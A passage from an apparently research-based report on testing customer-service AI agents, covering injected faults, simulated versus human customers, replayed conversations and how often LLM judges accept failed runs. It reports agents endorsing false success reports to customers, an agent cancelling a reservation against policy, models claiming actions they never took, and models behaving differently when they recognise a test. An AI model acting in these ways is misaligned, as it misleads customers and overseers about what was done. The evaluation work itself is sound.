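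| Fault | Evidence before first use | Evidence only later | No evidence seen | Relied on the false result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return flight moved to before the outbound flight | 149 | 0 | 0 | 149 of 149 |
| Type of payment method changed | 150 | 0 | 0 | 89 of 150 |
| Option of an ordered item changed | 40 | 49 | 2 | 47 of 58 |
| Reservation update not saved, but reported as successful | 57 | 27 | 57 | 101 of 141 |

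For the unsaved update, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of those 101, the agent never saw contrary evidence, and in 27 it saw the evidence only after using the report. The agent could be said to have neglected evidence in only the other 17. Agents relied on the false report in 17 of the 57 runs (30%) where they saw the unchanged reservation in time and in all 84 where they didn't, a difference that isn't visible in the overall rate of 72%.

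Checking first doesn't necessarily cause the better result, because a model that checks may also be more careful in other ways. Agents also didn't always use evidence they already had. In the case of the impossible flight dates, every agent relied on the wrong date even though both were in the same record. The agents may have had no particular reason to compare the dates, but a human travel agent would probably have noticed the conflict.

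The five models used the same scaffold but differed widely on the unsaved update. GPT-5.6 Luna rechecked the reservation before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs and was misled once. DeepSeek V4 Pro never rechecked it and was misled in all 30 of its runs. GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same family as Luna, was misled in all 25. These results conflict with the idea that the scaffold matters more than the model. The best explanation is probably that a model's habit of checking helps only when it has another source to check. Agents in the communication study often had none, so a better model could do little.

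The interface also made a large difference. When He and colleagues removed a cue to reread the reservation, the agent reread it in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false report in all 115, up from 76. So a shop could get much of the benefit of a careful model by having the scaffold fetch the payment record after every refund, before the agent writes to the customer.

The timing of that check matters because a later correction doesn't undo what an agent has already done, and a customer may have left after the first message. Of the 27 agents that saw the evidence too late, 26 had stopped endorsing the false report by the end of the conversation. More worryingly, 14 of the 17 agents that had seen the evidence in advance and still relied on the report were still endorsing it at the end. A check after each refund would help the agents that saw the evidence late more than those that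 already had it.

Distinguishing between an agent that doesn't check and one that ignores evidence helps a shop choose a remedy. An automatic lookup supplies missing evidence but does not help if the agent disregards what it reads. Both failures belong in the overall failure rate, which may be all a shop needs if it only wants to know whether customers are told the truth.

The distinction is also hard to measure. He and colleagues had people review 120 runs and compared their labels with those of automated methods. A judge that received a description of the fault identified the exact step where the agent first relied on it in only 49% of the relevant runs. It also wrongly reported reliance in 16 of the 20 runs it judged where the agent had not relied on the fault. The study's main results come from the researchers' own automated labels, which matched the human labels on whether the agent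 relied on the fault in 111 of the 120 runs.

### From test results to fewer failures

None of these experiments shows that fault testing reduces failures after deployment, because they all took place in test environments and nobody tracked the agents in real use. The studies of error delivery and repeated actions come closest, because changes to the software improved results under injected faults. Customers might not notice the improvement if such faults are rare in practice.

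Suppose the shop has 10,000 conversations a month and the order lookup fails in 1% of them. If a fix raises the agent's success rate in those 100 conversations from 50% to 90%, the shop has 40 fewer failures a month. If the lookup fails in only 0.01% of conversations, the same fix prevents about one failure every two or three months. The failure mix from Iannillo and colleagues doesn't give the failure rate, because it shows only which failures people report most often. A shop can measure the rate from its own logs, at least for errors that its tools report.

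A fix can also cause new failures. When Woo and colleagues moved errors out of the tool's reply, most models retried more appropriately, but the Llama models kept retrying when they should have given up. A team that tested only temporary faults on one model could have missed this problem and released the change as an improvement.

A company with many agents could measure the benefit directly by choosing at random which agents go through fault testing and repair before release, then comparing their failures with those of the others over several months. It would have to check payment records as well as count complaints, because customers may not notice a silent fault.

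## Simulated users and invented test data compared with real ones

Almost all the experiments described so far used invented orders and simulated customers. This makes tests affordable and repeatable, but the results apply to a real shop only if these orders and customers resemble real ones closely enough.

A test of a refund agent can replace real elements with substitutes in three places. The test writer may invent the task and the records, such as a customer named Ana and her order for headphones. A user simulator may play Ana, and a mock or hand-written trajectory may replace the model's own output. Each substitute can fail independently of the others. For example, a test may use real past orders but simulate an unrealistically patient customer, or the database may be tidier than the shop's even when the customers are human.

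### Why developers use substitutes

Invented records keep customers' names and addresses out of test systems. They also come with known answers, because an author who sets the delivery date knows whether the policy allows a refund. They can also cover rare events. If a shop gets only one request a month to return one of two identical items for a gift card, it would need more than four years to collect 50 real examples, but it could write 50 in a day.

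User simulators are cheap. *UserProxyBench* tested seven models as simulated customers, and the customer's side of a conversation cost between 0.6 and 18 cents. Hiring a person to play the customer means paying for about ten minutes of their time per conversation.

Mocked model output lets a developer test how the scaffold reacts to a malformed tool call that the real model might produce once in ten thousand runs.

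### People in the simulator's place

Two research teams replaced the simulated customers in τ-bench with people. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, January 2026) reports on roughly 340 participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant attempted 4 of 18 retail tasks by chatting with an agent that used GPT-4o, now an old model. To choose the 18 tasks, the researchers had first run the retail tasks five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer, then picked three tasks at each level of success, from zero out of five to five out of five. This selection fixed the simulated success rate at 50%. With the American participants, the agent's success rate was 45.2%.

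That difference is small partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On tasks that the agent had never completed with a simulated customer, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with Americans. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded in only 39.0%. To stop such errors from cancelling, Seshadri and colleagues calculated a calibration error,

Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|,

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with humans and simulators at difficulty level i, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level. It came to 15.1 percentage points.

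Even a perfect simulator would probably have had some calibration error, because the same five runs determined both which tasks were chosen and the value of sᵢ. A task with a true success rate of 30% fails five times in a row about 17% of the time, so tasks chosen for having no successes will tend to do better in any later test. Running the simulator again on the chosen tasks would have shown how much of the error came from this selection.

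The differences between groups of customers are harder to dismiss. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with white Americans who mostly spoke Standard American English, but in 39.4% with Black Americans who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English. The calibration errors were 11.7 and 20.3 points, respectively. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A shop that tests with one simulator would get a single success rate, which would not show that the agent serves some customers worse.

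*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026) reports a larger comparison, in which 451 people living in the United States played the customers in all 165 retail and airline tasks, with three conversations per task. The agent used GPT-5.2 and succeeded in 63.6% of conversations. The researchers then tested the same agent with 31 simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models produced a higher success rate than people did, up to 77.8%. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour produced lower rates, but Zhou, Sun and colleagues think this was because the models followed their complicated instructions badly.

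Neither study shows whether simulators rank agents in the wrong order, because the human participants in each study talked to only one agent. A shop can still pick the best agent if a simulator adds 10 points to every agent's score, but it may pick the wrong one if the simulator adds 15 points to an agent that rarely asks questions and 5 to a more careful one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that the ranking of the simulators stayed mostly the same, but this does not show whether simulators rank agents correctly.

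The participants weren't quite real customers either, since they were pursuing someone else's refund. People who want their own money back are unlikely to forget what they are asking for. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulators. Some of the human mistakes probably came from the role-playing. On the other hand, Zhou, Sun and colleagues had GPT-5 screen out conversations with poor role-playing or careless survey answers. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject the most confused or abrupt participants, the remaining ones would be easier to serve than real customers.

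Participants also disagreed with τ-bench's scoring. They considered 70.6% of the conversations it scored as failures to be successful, and a third of those it scored as successes to be failures or only partly successful. The scores could still be right, because a customer who gets a refund that the policy forbids would presumably call the conversation a success.

### How simulated customers differ

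The table compares people with GPT-4o as the simulated customer in the March study.

| Share of customer messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain words like "please" or "thanks" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers are too cooperative, probably because developers train the underlying models to be helpful. When the agent makes a mistake, a simulator often apologises and suggests another way forward, while a person may just write "Wrong reservation" twice. In one task, a participant returning an air purifier gave details only when asked and wasn't sure which order it belonged to. The participant took eight turns to finish, compared with three for GPT-4o.

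Simulators also reveal information too early. Their prompt contains the customer's name, order and wishes, and they can recite all of it in the first message. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured how often this happens on 375 tasks from telecom, airline, retail and banking, keeping GPT-5.5 as the agent and changing only the model that played the customer. Every simulator had instructions to withhold specific information until the agent asked for it, but one still opened a conversation by giving the customer's name and phone number.

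The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulated customer. In 24.4% of the agent's successful runs, the simulator had broken at least one of its instructions. Leaks were the most common violation. For example, if a simulated refund customer opens with their email address and order number, testers can't tell whether the agent would have asked for them. Leaks changed the success rate by only about 4 points on average, so a team that looked only at the benchmark score wouldn't notice them. But the agent made about one fewer tool call in successful runs with a leak.

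Ending the conversation too early has a much more visible effect. In an earlier airline example, the simulated customer accepted a new booking and ended the conversation before the agent could make it. Jain and Sandhu group early stopping with other departures from the customer's goal, such as accepting an outcome that the instructions forbid. They found only 134 such departures, compared with 480 leaks, but these lowered the agent's success rate by an average of 52 points. The benchmark counts these runs as agent failures, so a team could spend days repairing an agent that did nothing wrong.

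These figures depend on Claude Opus 4.8, which both wrote the criteria and graded the simulators. In a separate check of 658 telecom conversations, a program found 54 in which the simulated customer skipped a required action, and 23 of those had passed every criterion. The benchmark also measures how well simulators follow instructions, not how realistic they are. Real customers sometimes give their order number without being asked, so a simulator that never did so would be unrealistic.

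### Whether better simulators narrow the gap

The evidence is mixed and depends on which gap one means. Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined behaviour, task outcomes and ratings of the agent into a score from 0 to 100. Groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, while the best simulator scored 76.0 and the worst 46.9. The choice of simulator therefore matters a lot, but even the best one is clearly distinguishable from people.

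Predictions of the success rate look much better. GPT-4o had a calibration error of 9.6 points, not much worse than the 8.1 points between different groups of people, yet its communication style scored only 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people. The newer GPT-5.1 wrote more like a person, but its calibration error was 17.2 points. A simulator can apparently predict success rates well without sounding human. But the calibration error averages over tasks of similar difficulty, so a simulator can still be wrong about individual tasks.

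Telling the simulator to act more like a person doesn't reliably help. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and push back. In a trial on 50 tasks, this reduced the share of polite messages from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. However, the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the calibration error increased from 18 to 29 points. Seshadri and colleagues tried limiting only politeness. The simulator then predicted results more accurately for Indian and Kenyan participants and speakers of African American Vernacular English, but less accurately for Nigerian participants and speakers of Standard American English.

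A bad user simulator can make an agent look worse as well as better. In *UserProxyBench*, the agent had its lowest success rate when GPT-5.4-mini simulated the user, following all its instructions in 60% of conversations. The agent had its highest success rate with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which followed all its instructions in 86%.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026) provides the missing test of whether simulated users rank agents as real users do. The study used 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents to create websites, games, designs and similar products. Six simulators replayed these sessions with nine agents. The researchers then compared two rankings of the agents, one based on how satisfied the simulated users seemed and the other on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent.

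The simulator that ranked the nine agents best reached a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.67, which means it put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. The simulator that behaved most like real users overall reached only 0.44, or about 26 pairs, while random guessing would average 18. The four-pair difference could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that the less realistic simulator is better at ranking. The results are stronger evidence that neither simulator is good enough to separate agents of similar quality. Both correlations may even be inflated, because the same model classified the reactions of real and simulated users and could have made the same mistakes with both.

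Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also tested the measures used to evaluate simulators. They deliberately made a simulator worse in ten ways, such as telling it to approve broken work, cutting its conversations short or making it favour one agent, and checked whether its quality scores fell. Sets of measures from three earlier projects each detected only five or six of the ten changes. All three missed the favouritism, and their combined scores were higher for simulators that approved broken work.

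The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten, but this is less impressive because they designed it in response to these gaps. It works much better on averages than on individual conversations. A cut-off that let through 5% of the spoiled conversations kept only 10% of the normal ones. Some of its measures of realism gave better scores to conversations that stopped early, because the normal simulator talked for longer than real users.

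In one session, a simulated user wanted a logo and a banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files and another delivered only text prompts for an image generator, but the user called both results "perfect". A simulated refund customer could likewise thank the agent for a refund that never reached the database. It therefore seems unwise to use a simulated customer's satisfaction to decide whether a run passed.

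### Why mocked model output misses failures

Mocking the model removes the component that developers understand least. The mock in the refund agent's unit test returns a single tidy call for $35, but the real model might behave differently in several ways:

- It writes "I'll process that now" before the call, and the scaffold expects nothing but the call.
- It requests the refund and the policy in the same reply, so the money leaves before the model has read the policy.
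- It repeats the refund call because the payment service replied slowly.
- It reads a delivery date of 03/04 as 3 April instead of 4 March, and refuses a refund that is due or grants one that isn't.

The mocked test would pass in all four cases. These variations aren't unusual. In the experiments described earlier, agents often changed the order of their actions between runs, and one kept calling the same broken tool.

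A mock's replies also don't depend on what happens during the test. If the refund tool returns an error because the amount exceeds the order total, a mock with two prepared replies will still send the second one, such as "Your refund is on its way". The test can't show whether the model would have taken the error into account. Models also sometimes report actions without making the tool calls for them. In one telecom task in *UserProxyBench*, the model playing the customer claimed to be turning off Airplane Mode but never did. A mock that always pairs the right words with the right call can't reproduce this failure.

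Invented trajectories have a similar weakness. Someone who writes an example of a bad run may make the mistake more obvious than it would be in a real run, and a judge or overseer tested on that example would then seem better at finding mistakes than it is.

A team can measure how much its mocks leave out by running the same scenarios with the real model and counting the replies that don't resemble any mock. Saving the replies that caused problems and using them as new mocks is a good way to keep known failures from returning.

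### Replaying recorded conversations

A recorded trajectory contains a real customer's words and real tool results, which makes it an appealing alternative to invented data. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a testing method but doesn't try it out. It lists four ways to fill a human role: real people, fixed rules, models and replayed recordings. Wang, He and colleagues warn against using a recording to infer how a person would have responded to something else.

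Suppose the old refund agent looked up an order, read the policy and asked "Shall I refund your card?", and the customer replied "Yes, please". The shop now replays the conversation with a new agent. As long as the new agent makes the same lookups, the recorded results still apply. But if it asks for the customer's postcode first, the recorded reply makes no sense. If it checks the courier's record, the recording contains no result for that call. And if it refunds only half the amount, every later result that shows a full refund is false.

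The new agent may make a better choice than the old one, such as asking a sensible question. A test that requires it to follow the recording would penalise it for that question, and continuing with the old results would mean scoring it on a conversation that could never have happened.

Developers can replay less of the conversation or make more of it live.

| Method | Tool results | Customer's replies | Main limit |
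|---|---|---|---|
| Full replay | Recorded | Recorded | Invalid once the agent acts differently |
| Replay, then one new step | Recorded up to the new step | Recorded up to the new step | Doesn't show how the conversation ends |
| Restored environment | Live after the restore point | Simulated after the restore point | Needs a complete copy of the earlier state |
| Fresh run | Live throughout | Simulated throughout | Repeats the routine early steps every time |

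*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) compared fresh runs with runs resumed from a restored environment on τ-bench tasks. Its system, DIVERT, saves the conversation, the agent's state and the tools' data before each customer message. A model picks a point where a different reply could change the outcome and writes three alternatives. DIVERT then restores the saved state, sends the alternative that differs most from the original, and lets the agent continue with working tools.

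On the airline tasks, six fresh runs per task used 1.1 million tokens (the units of text that models process) and found failures in 40 tasks. Two fresh runs plus four restored ones found slightly more, with failures in 43 tasks, and used 1.0 million tokens. However, restored runs that start from the same conversation aren't independent, and DIVERT deliberately looks for unusual replies, so its failure rate doesn't estimate how often the agent fails in normal use. The simulator may also have caused some of the failures. A judge rated about 25% of the alternative replies and 28% of the original simulated ones as not matching the customer's intent.

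Restoring the environment is easy when all the tools run on a test database. It is much harder when the agent uses an outside courier's website, which the shop can't reset to an earlier state.

### Evaluations built from real traffic

AI developers with many users can test new models on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to predict the share after release. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

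The predictions were right 92% of the time about whether a type of disallowed content would become more or less common, counting only types whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts were right 54% of the time. Across all types of misbehaviour, the predictions were right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the researchers finalised their main predictions before looking at the real rates, although they had updated their method after the model's release.

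For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared their simulation's predictions with the simple assumption that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation's predictions were better in only 11 of 20 categories. However, they were better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

The simulation's largest error involved GPT-5.4 sometimes using web search as a calculator. The simulation predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The researchers found that their largest errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the live system, and estimated that without these differences the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Testing with real customer messages is therefore not enough if the agent's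 tools behave differently in the test, especially for a refund agent, which depends on its tools far more than a typical chat does.

The same model graded the replies before and after release, so the comparison measures how well the method predicts the grader's verdicts. If the grader fails to detect some kind of misbehaviour, both rates will be too low and the prediction will still look accurate.

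Privacy rules limit which conversations a developer can use. OpenAI says it automatically removed identifying information, published only aggregate results, and used only conversations from people who allow their data to be used for improving models. People who opt out may well have more sensitive conversations. Williams and colleagues also excluded business accounts, temporary chats, the coding agent Codex, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files. The sample would therefore miss most companies' customer-service agents and conversations in which a customer sends a photo of broken headphones.

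The refund shop would have an extra problem with removing personal details, because the agent can't look up an order if its number is deleted from the conversation. The shop would have to replace every name and number with an invented one, and make the same replacements in a copy of the database. A shop that hasn't launched its agent yet has only conversations between customers and human staff to use.

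Outside researchers rarely have access to such data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains volunteers' conversations with older models from 2023 and 2024. Using about 100,000 of these conversations, they predicted the real rates of misbehaviour in newer OpenAI models to within a factor of about three on average. But for six agent-related categories, such as misrepresenting completed work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. About two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, so they contain little of what makes agents difficult to test.

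### Whether models recognise a test

Invented data can also give misleading results because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. OpenAI reports that this has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend.

Developers usually measure recognition by counting how often a model states that it is being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes comparing this rate between safety tests and real traffic. A high rate in the tests suggests that they look contrived. The count can be too low, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. It can also be too high, because a model tested on attempts to get around its safeguards may point out the attempt, as it reasonably could with a real attacker.

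Starting simulations from real conversations seems to help. Williams and colleagues found that models mentioned being tested about as often in simulated deployment as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests.

Agent benchmarks contain many clues that the agent is being tested. In *Lost in Simulation*, customers gave email addresses like user.b63@example.com, a domain reserved for examples. The study didn't investigate whether the agent noticed. A shop could check whether such clues change the agent's behaviour by sending the same refund requests with obviously invented details and with realistic ones, then comparing how often the agent breaks the policy. This would measure the effect whether or not its output mentions a test.

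### What synthetic tests can establish

A single failure on invented data shows that an agent can fail in that way, provided the simulated customer followed its instructions and the scoring was correct. If the refund agent sends money to the wrong card for Ana, an invented customer, it could do the same for a real one. Synthetic tests also work well for fixed rules in the scaffold, such as a block on refunds above the order total, because those rules don't depend on how customers write.

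Comparing two versions of an agent with the same simulator is reasonable for many changes, but riskier for changes that affect the conversation. Suppose a shop rewrites its agent's prompt so that the agent asks fewer questions. With real customers, the agent might start guessing which order they mean. A simulator that volunteers every detail would hide this problem, and the new version could look faster and equally reliable.

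A success rate with simulated customers isn't an estimate of the success rate with real ones until someone has compared the two for that agent and that kind of task. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from every domain, and reporting whether the agents' ranking stays the same. The refund shop could also have an employee approve every refund in the agent's first few hundred real conversations. This would be slow, but it would show how the agent handles customers who have their own money at stake.

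## How often judges and overseers are wrong

Whether a test uses real or simulated customers, a team that relies on a judge to decide which conversations succeeded needs to know how often the judge is wrong. It also needs to know this about any overseer that can block the agent's actions.

### How to validate a judge

To validate a judge, a team draws a sample of trajectories and has experts label each one as a success or a failure without seeing the judge's verdict. The team then runs the judge on the same sample and calculates two rates. The true acceptance rate is the share of successful trajectories that the judge accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of failed trajectories that it accepts.

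Suppose the refund shop's experts label 200 conversations and find 160 successes and 40 failures. The judge accepts 156 of the successes and 30 of the failures, so its accuracy is

(156 + 10) / 200 = 83%.

The judge's overall accuracy is 83%, but a judge that accepted every conversation without reading it would reach 80%. Its true acceptance rate is 97.5%, and its false acceptance rate is 75%, which means it accepts three in four botched refunds.

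The 75% is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 60% to 86%, because it is based on only 40 failures. Finding enough failures takes more labelling when the agent rarely fails. If it fails 5% of the time, the experts have to label about 800 random conversations to find 40 failures. They can save work by labelling more of the conversations that look like failures, as long as they weight the results to match the normal mix of conversations.

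*AgentRewardBench* (Lù and colleagues, 2025) was an early large validation of judges for agents that operate websites. It compared experts' labels for 1,302 trajectories with the verdicts of 12 judges and of the benchmarks' own rule-based scoring. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) highlights the AgentRewardBench finding that rule-based scoring under-reported how often agents succeeded, so fixed rules can be too strict as well as too lenient.

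The experts could be wrong too. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) re-analysed the benchmark's test set and found that two experts gave the same label to 89.3% of the 84 trajectories they both reviewed. When a judge agrees with a single expert about 90% of the time, further improvements are hard to measure because the remaining disagreements may be the expert's mistakes.

### A consistent judge that accepts almost everything

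Teams sometimes check a judge by running it twice and comparing the verdicts. Im did this with GPT-4.1 mini, which judged 2,160 conversations from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench using the messages and tool calls. It gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of conversations but agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2%. The benchmark's scoring compares the final database and the required actions with a reference.

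High self-agreement shows only that the judge's errors aren't random. A judge that accepts everything agrees with itself 100% of the time, and this one accepted about 96% of all conversations, including 929 of the 1,007 that the benchmark marked as failures.

To find out which scorer was right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 conversations without seeing either scorer's verdict, then weighted the results to represent all 2,160. The benchmark's verdicts on whether the agent had handled the task correctly matched their labels in 81.8% of cases, and the judge's matched in 58.4%. Im reports each scorer's errors as shares of all conversations, so the acceptance rates below come from dividing those errors by the shares of failed and successful conversations.

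| Scorer | Accuracy | False acceptance rate | True acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 57% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 58% | 92% | 97% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 62% | 88% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74% | 30% | 77% |
| Write check | 77% | 50% | 97% |
| Benchmark's own scoring | 82% | 16% | 80% |

The write check is a simple program that compares whether the task called for a database change with whether the agent made one. GPT-5.6 Sol was a far better judge than the much older GPT-4.1 mini, but it also rejected nearly a quarter of the correct conversations.

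The benchmark was right more often than the judge, but it still marked as failed about one in five conversations that the two people considered correct. When the benchmark and the judge disagree, a team should suspect the judge first but not assume that the benchmark is right.

Neither was useful for checking whether the agent had followed the policy. All the scorers in Im's main comparison did slightly worse than always answering "compliant", which was right in 68.8% of cases. A database comparison can't detect the corrupt successes that Cao and colleagues found. The labels are also less reliable here, since the two people initially agreed on policy compliance in 65% of conversations, and in 74% after they clarified the criterion.

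The two annotators disagreed about at least one label in 62 of the 120 conversations and settled their disagreements in a meeting. Both work for the same organisation, so their labels are less independent than Im would have liked. However, the judge still did much worse than the benchmark on the tasks when Im used only the labels they had agreed on from the start.

### Forbidden actions and strict judges

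The worst errors for a business are probably those where the agent changes something it should have left alone. In one of Im's conversations, an airline customer asked for a cancellation that the policy didn't allow, and the agent cancelled the reservation anyway. The conversation ended politely and the judge passed it.

The 120 labelled conversations included 11 such forbidden changes. GPT-4.1 mini approved all 11 when given a shortened transcript and 10 when given the full one. Sol approved 6.

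The write check caught all 11 because Im counted a conversation among them only if the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for, and the check flags every such change. A fairer measure is how many of all the wrong decisions about changing the database it caught, which was 24 of 53. Most of those it missed were changes that the task called for but the agent made with the wrong content or at the wrong time. In the refund shop, this check would detect a refund on an order outside the return window but not a refund to the wrong card.

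Giving the judge the policy barely affected GPT-4.1 mini. With the policy, Sol caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it also marked as failures 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered correct in every respect. Testing Sol only on bad conversations would have missed these false alarms and made the policy look like a complete fix.

A judge's strictness can also change which agent looks better. Li had four judges score older τ-bench conversations by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the retail tasks, Claude's success rate was 9 points higher than GPT-4o's by the database comparison, but 17.8 points lower when GPT-6 Sol was the judge.

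Much of the reversal seems to come from a rule in the policy that agents must not call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation and GPT-4o broke it much less often, but the database comparison doesn't check for it. Sol cited the rule in almost a third of its explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations. Sol wasn't necessarily wrong, since it was prompted to judge whether the agent had followed the policy. A shop has to decide whether it cares about such a rule before it can measure its judge's accuracy.

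### Error rates that change with the task and the agent

Li's results suggest that reusing a judge's measured error rates is risky, because the rates can depend on the text being evaluated.

In the AgentRewardBench data, the judges accepted an average of 12.4% of failed runs on tasks that no other agent had solved, compared with 23% to 26% on tasks that at least one other agent had solved. This may be because failures on solvable tasks are often near misses, which look more like successes. Li predicted the same pattern for coding tasks but found the opposite. On SWE-bench Verified, an issue being solved by all the other agents rather than none was associated with a 38 to 48 point drop in false acceptance. So teams can't generally use task difficulty to predict how lenient a judge will be.

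How often judges accept failed runs also varies between agents. One judge based on GPT-4o accepted 4.7% of one web agent's failed runs and 17.9% of another's. Part of this difference could be because the agents failed different tasks, so Li also compared failures on the same tasks. Judges tended to accept failures by the strongest agent more often and failures by the weakest less often, but with only four agents this could easily be chance.

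The evidence from coding agents is much stronger. Li collected patches by 35 versions of one agent, with different models and settings, for the same 250 software issues. Three judges read each issue and patch but couldn't run the code, and Li compared their verdicts with the results of the projects' tests.

| Judge | Median false acceptance rate | Range across agents | Median true acceptance rate |
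|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 77.8% |

Judges accepted the failed patches of better agents more often, even on the same issues. The average rank correlation between an agent's success rate and how often judges accepted its failed patches was 0.82. It was 0.94 in a follow-up with eight versions of another coding agent, but the follow-up reused the same 250 issues, so it is weaker evidence that the pattern holds for other tasks. After a team upgrades its agent to a stronger model, the judge may miss a larger share of failures than error rates measured on the old agent suggest.

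Some of the apparent mistakes may be faults in the tests. Li had GPT-5.5 review a sample of failed patches that most of the judges had accepted, this time with the official fix available, and it disputed the test result in 23% of cases. Adjusting for these disputes lowered the average false acceptance rates by only two to four points and hardly changed how they varied with the agent's ability. However, GPT-5.5 could miss the same errors as the judges, and no human engineer has reviewed the patches.

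Li also tested whether agents' closing messages persuade judges to accept bad work. Each judge scored the same patches with and without the message, in random order. The message changed the false acceptance rate by between −1.5 and +0.6 points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Persuasive summaries therefore don't seem to explain why stronger agents' failures pass more easily, at least for code. Customer-service agents might be different, because their messages are part of the work.

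### A favourable result on phones

Judges did much better in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026). Nine graduate students labelled 931 trajectories of agents using phone apps, and two to four people reviewed each one. The researchers tested six judging methods, each with five models. Accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%, compared with 52.8% for accepting every trajectory as successful.

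The best judge's ranking of 24 combinations of agent and benchmark also had a correlation of 0.97 with the ranking based on human labels. This is good evidence that a judge can be accurate enough to compare agents of clearly different quality. A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee correct success rates, but the more accurate judges also estimated success rates better.

Phone tasks may be easier to judge than refund conversations. A screenshot can show that an alarm is set for 7 am, but a customer-service transcript can read well even if the agent misapplied the policy. The labels were also fairly reliable, with pairs of students agreeing 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences.

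Judges with the same accuracy can still make different kinds of errors. On the AndroidWorld part of the data, judges based on GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B were both 88.8% accurate, but about 6% of the runs that the GPT judge accepted were actually failures, compared with 20% for the Qwen judge. Among the errors that most methods had in common, judges using GPT-5 mini mostly rejected successful runs, while those using Qwen mostly accepted failed ones, often ones in which the agent had ignored a condition such as finding the "nearest" car park. A shop worried about improper refunds would prefer a judge that errs towards rejecting.

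Wang and colleagues found that elaborate judging methods weren't reliably better than a simple one that showed the model 48 screenshots from the whole run. With GPT-5 mini, the simple method was 90.8% accurate, compared with 76.4% for a method that showed only the final screen and its layout. The two methods used different instructions, so the gap isn't due entirely to the extra screenshots.

### What the judge reads

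*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulated refund support desk to distinguish a judge's detection of real faults from its tendency to flag runs regardless. A script produces correct runs, and a program copies them and introduces one fault into each copy, such as skipping the eligibility check or refunding the wrong amount. Every run therefore has an exact label without human review. The test set had 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones.

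| Judge | What it reads | False acceptance rate | True acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Request and final reply | 38.7% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Every step | 14.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Every step | 1.0% | 0% |

The Llama judge caught 99% of the faulty runs but also rejected every clean run, so its verdicts are almost useless for distinguishing the two. In a test that contained only faulty runs, it would have looked excellent.

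The judge that read only the reply had a less obvious version of the same problem. For four of the six types of fault, the agent's reply was identical to the reply in the clean run, so the judge had no way to detect the fault. It still flagged 34% to 76% of these runs, depending on the type, and it flagged the matching clean runs equally often. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the judge's flag rate on the matching clean runs from its rate on the faulty ones, which gives zero for these four types.

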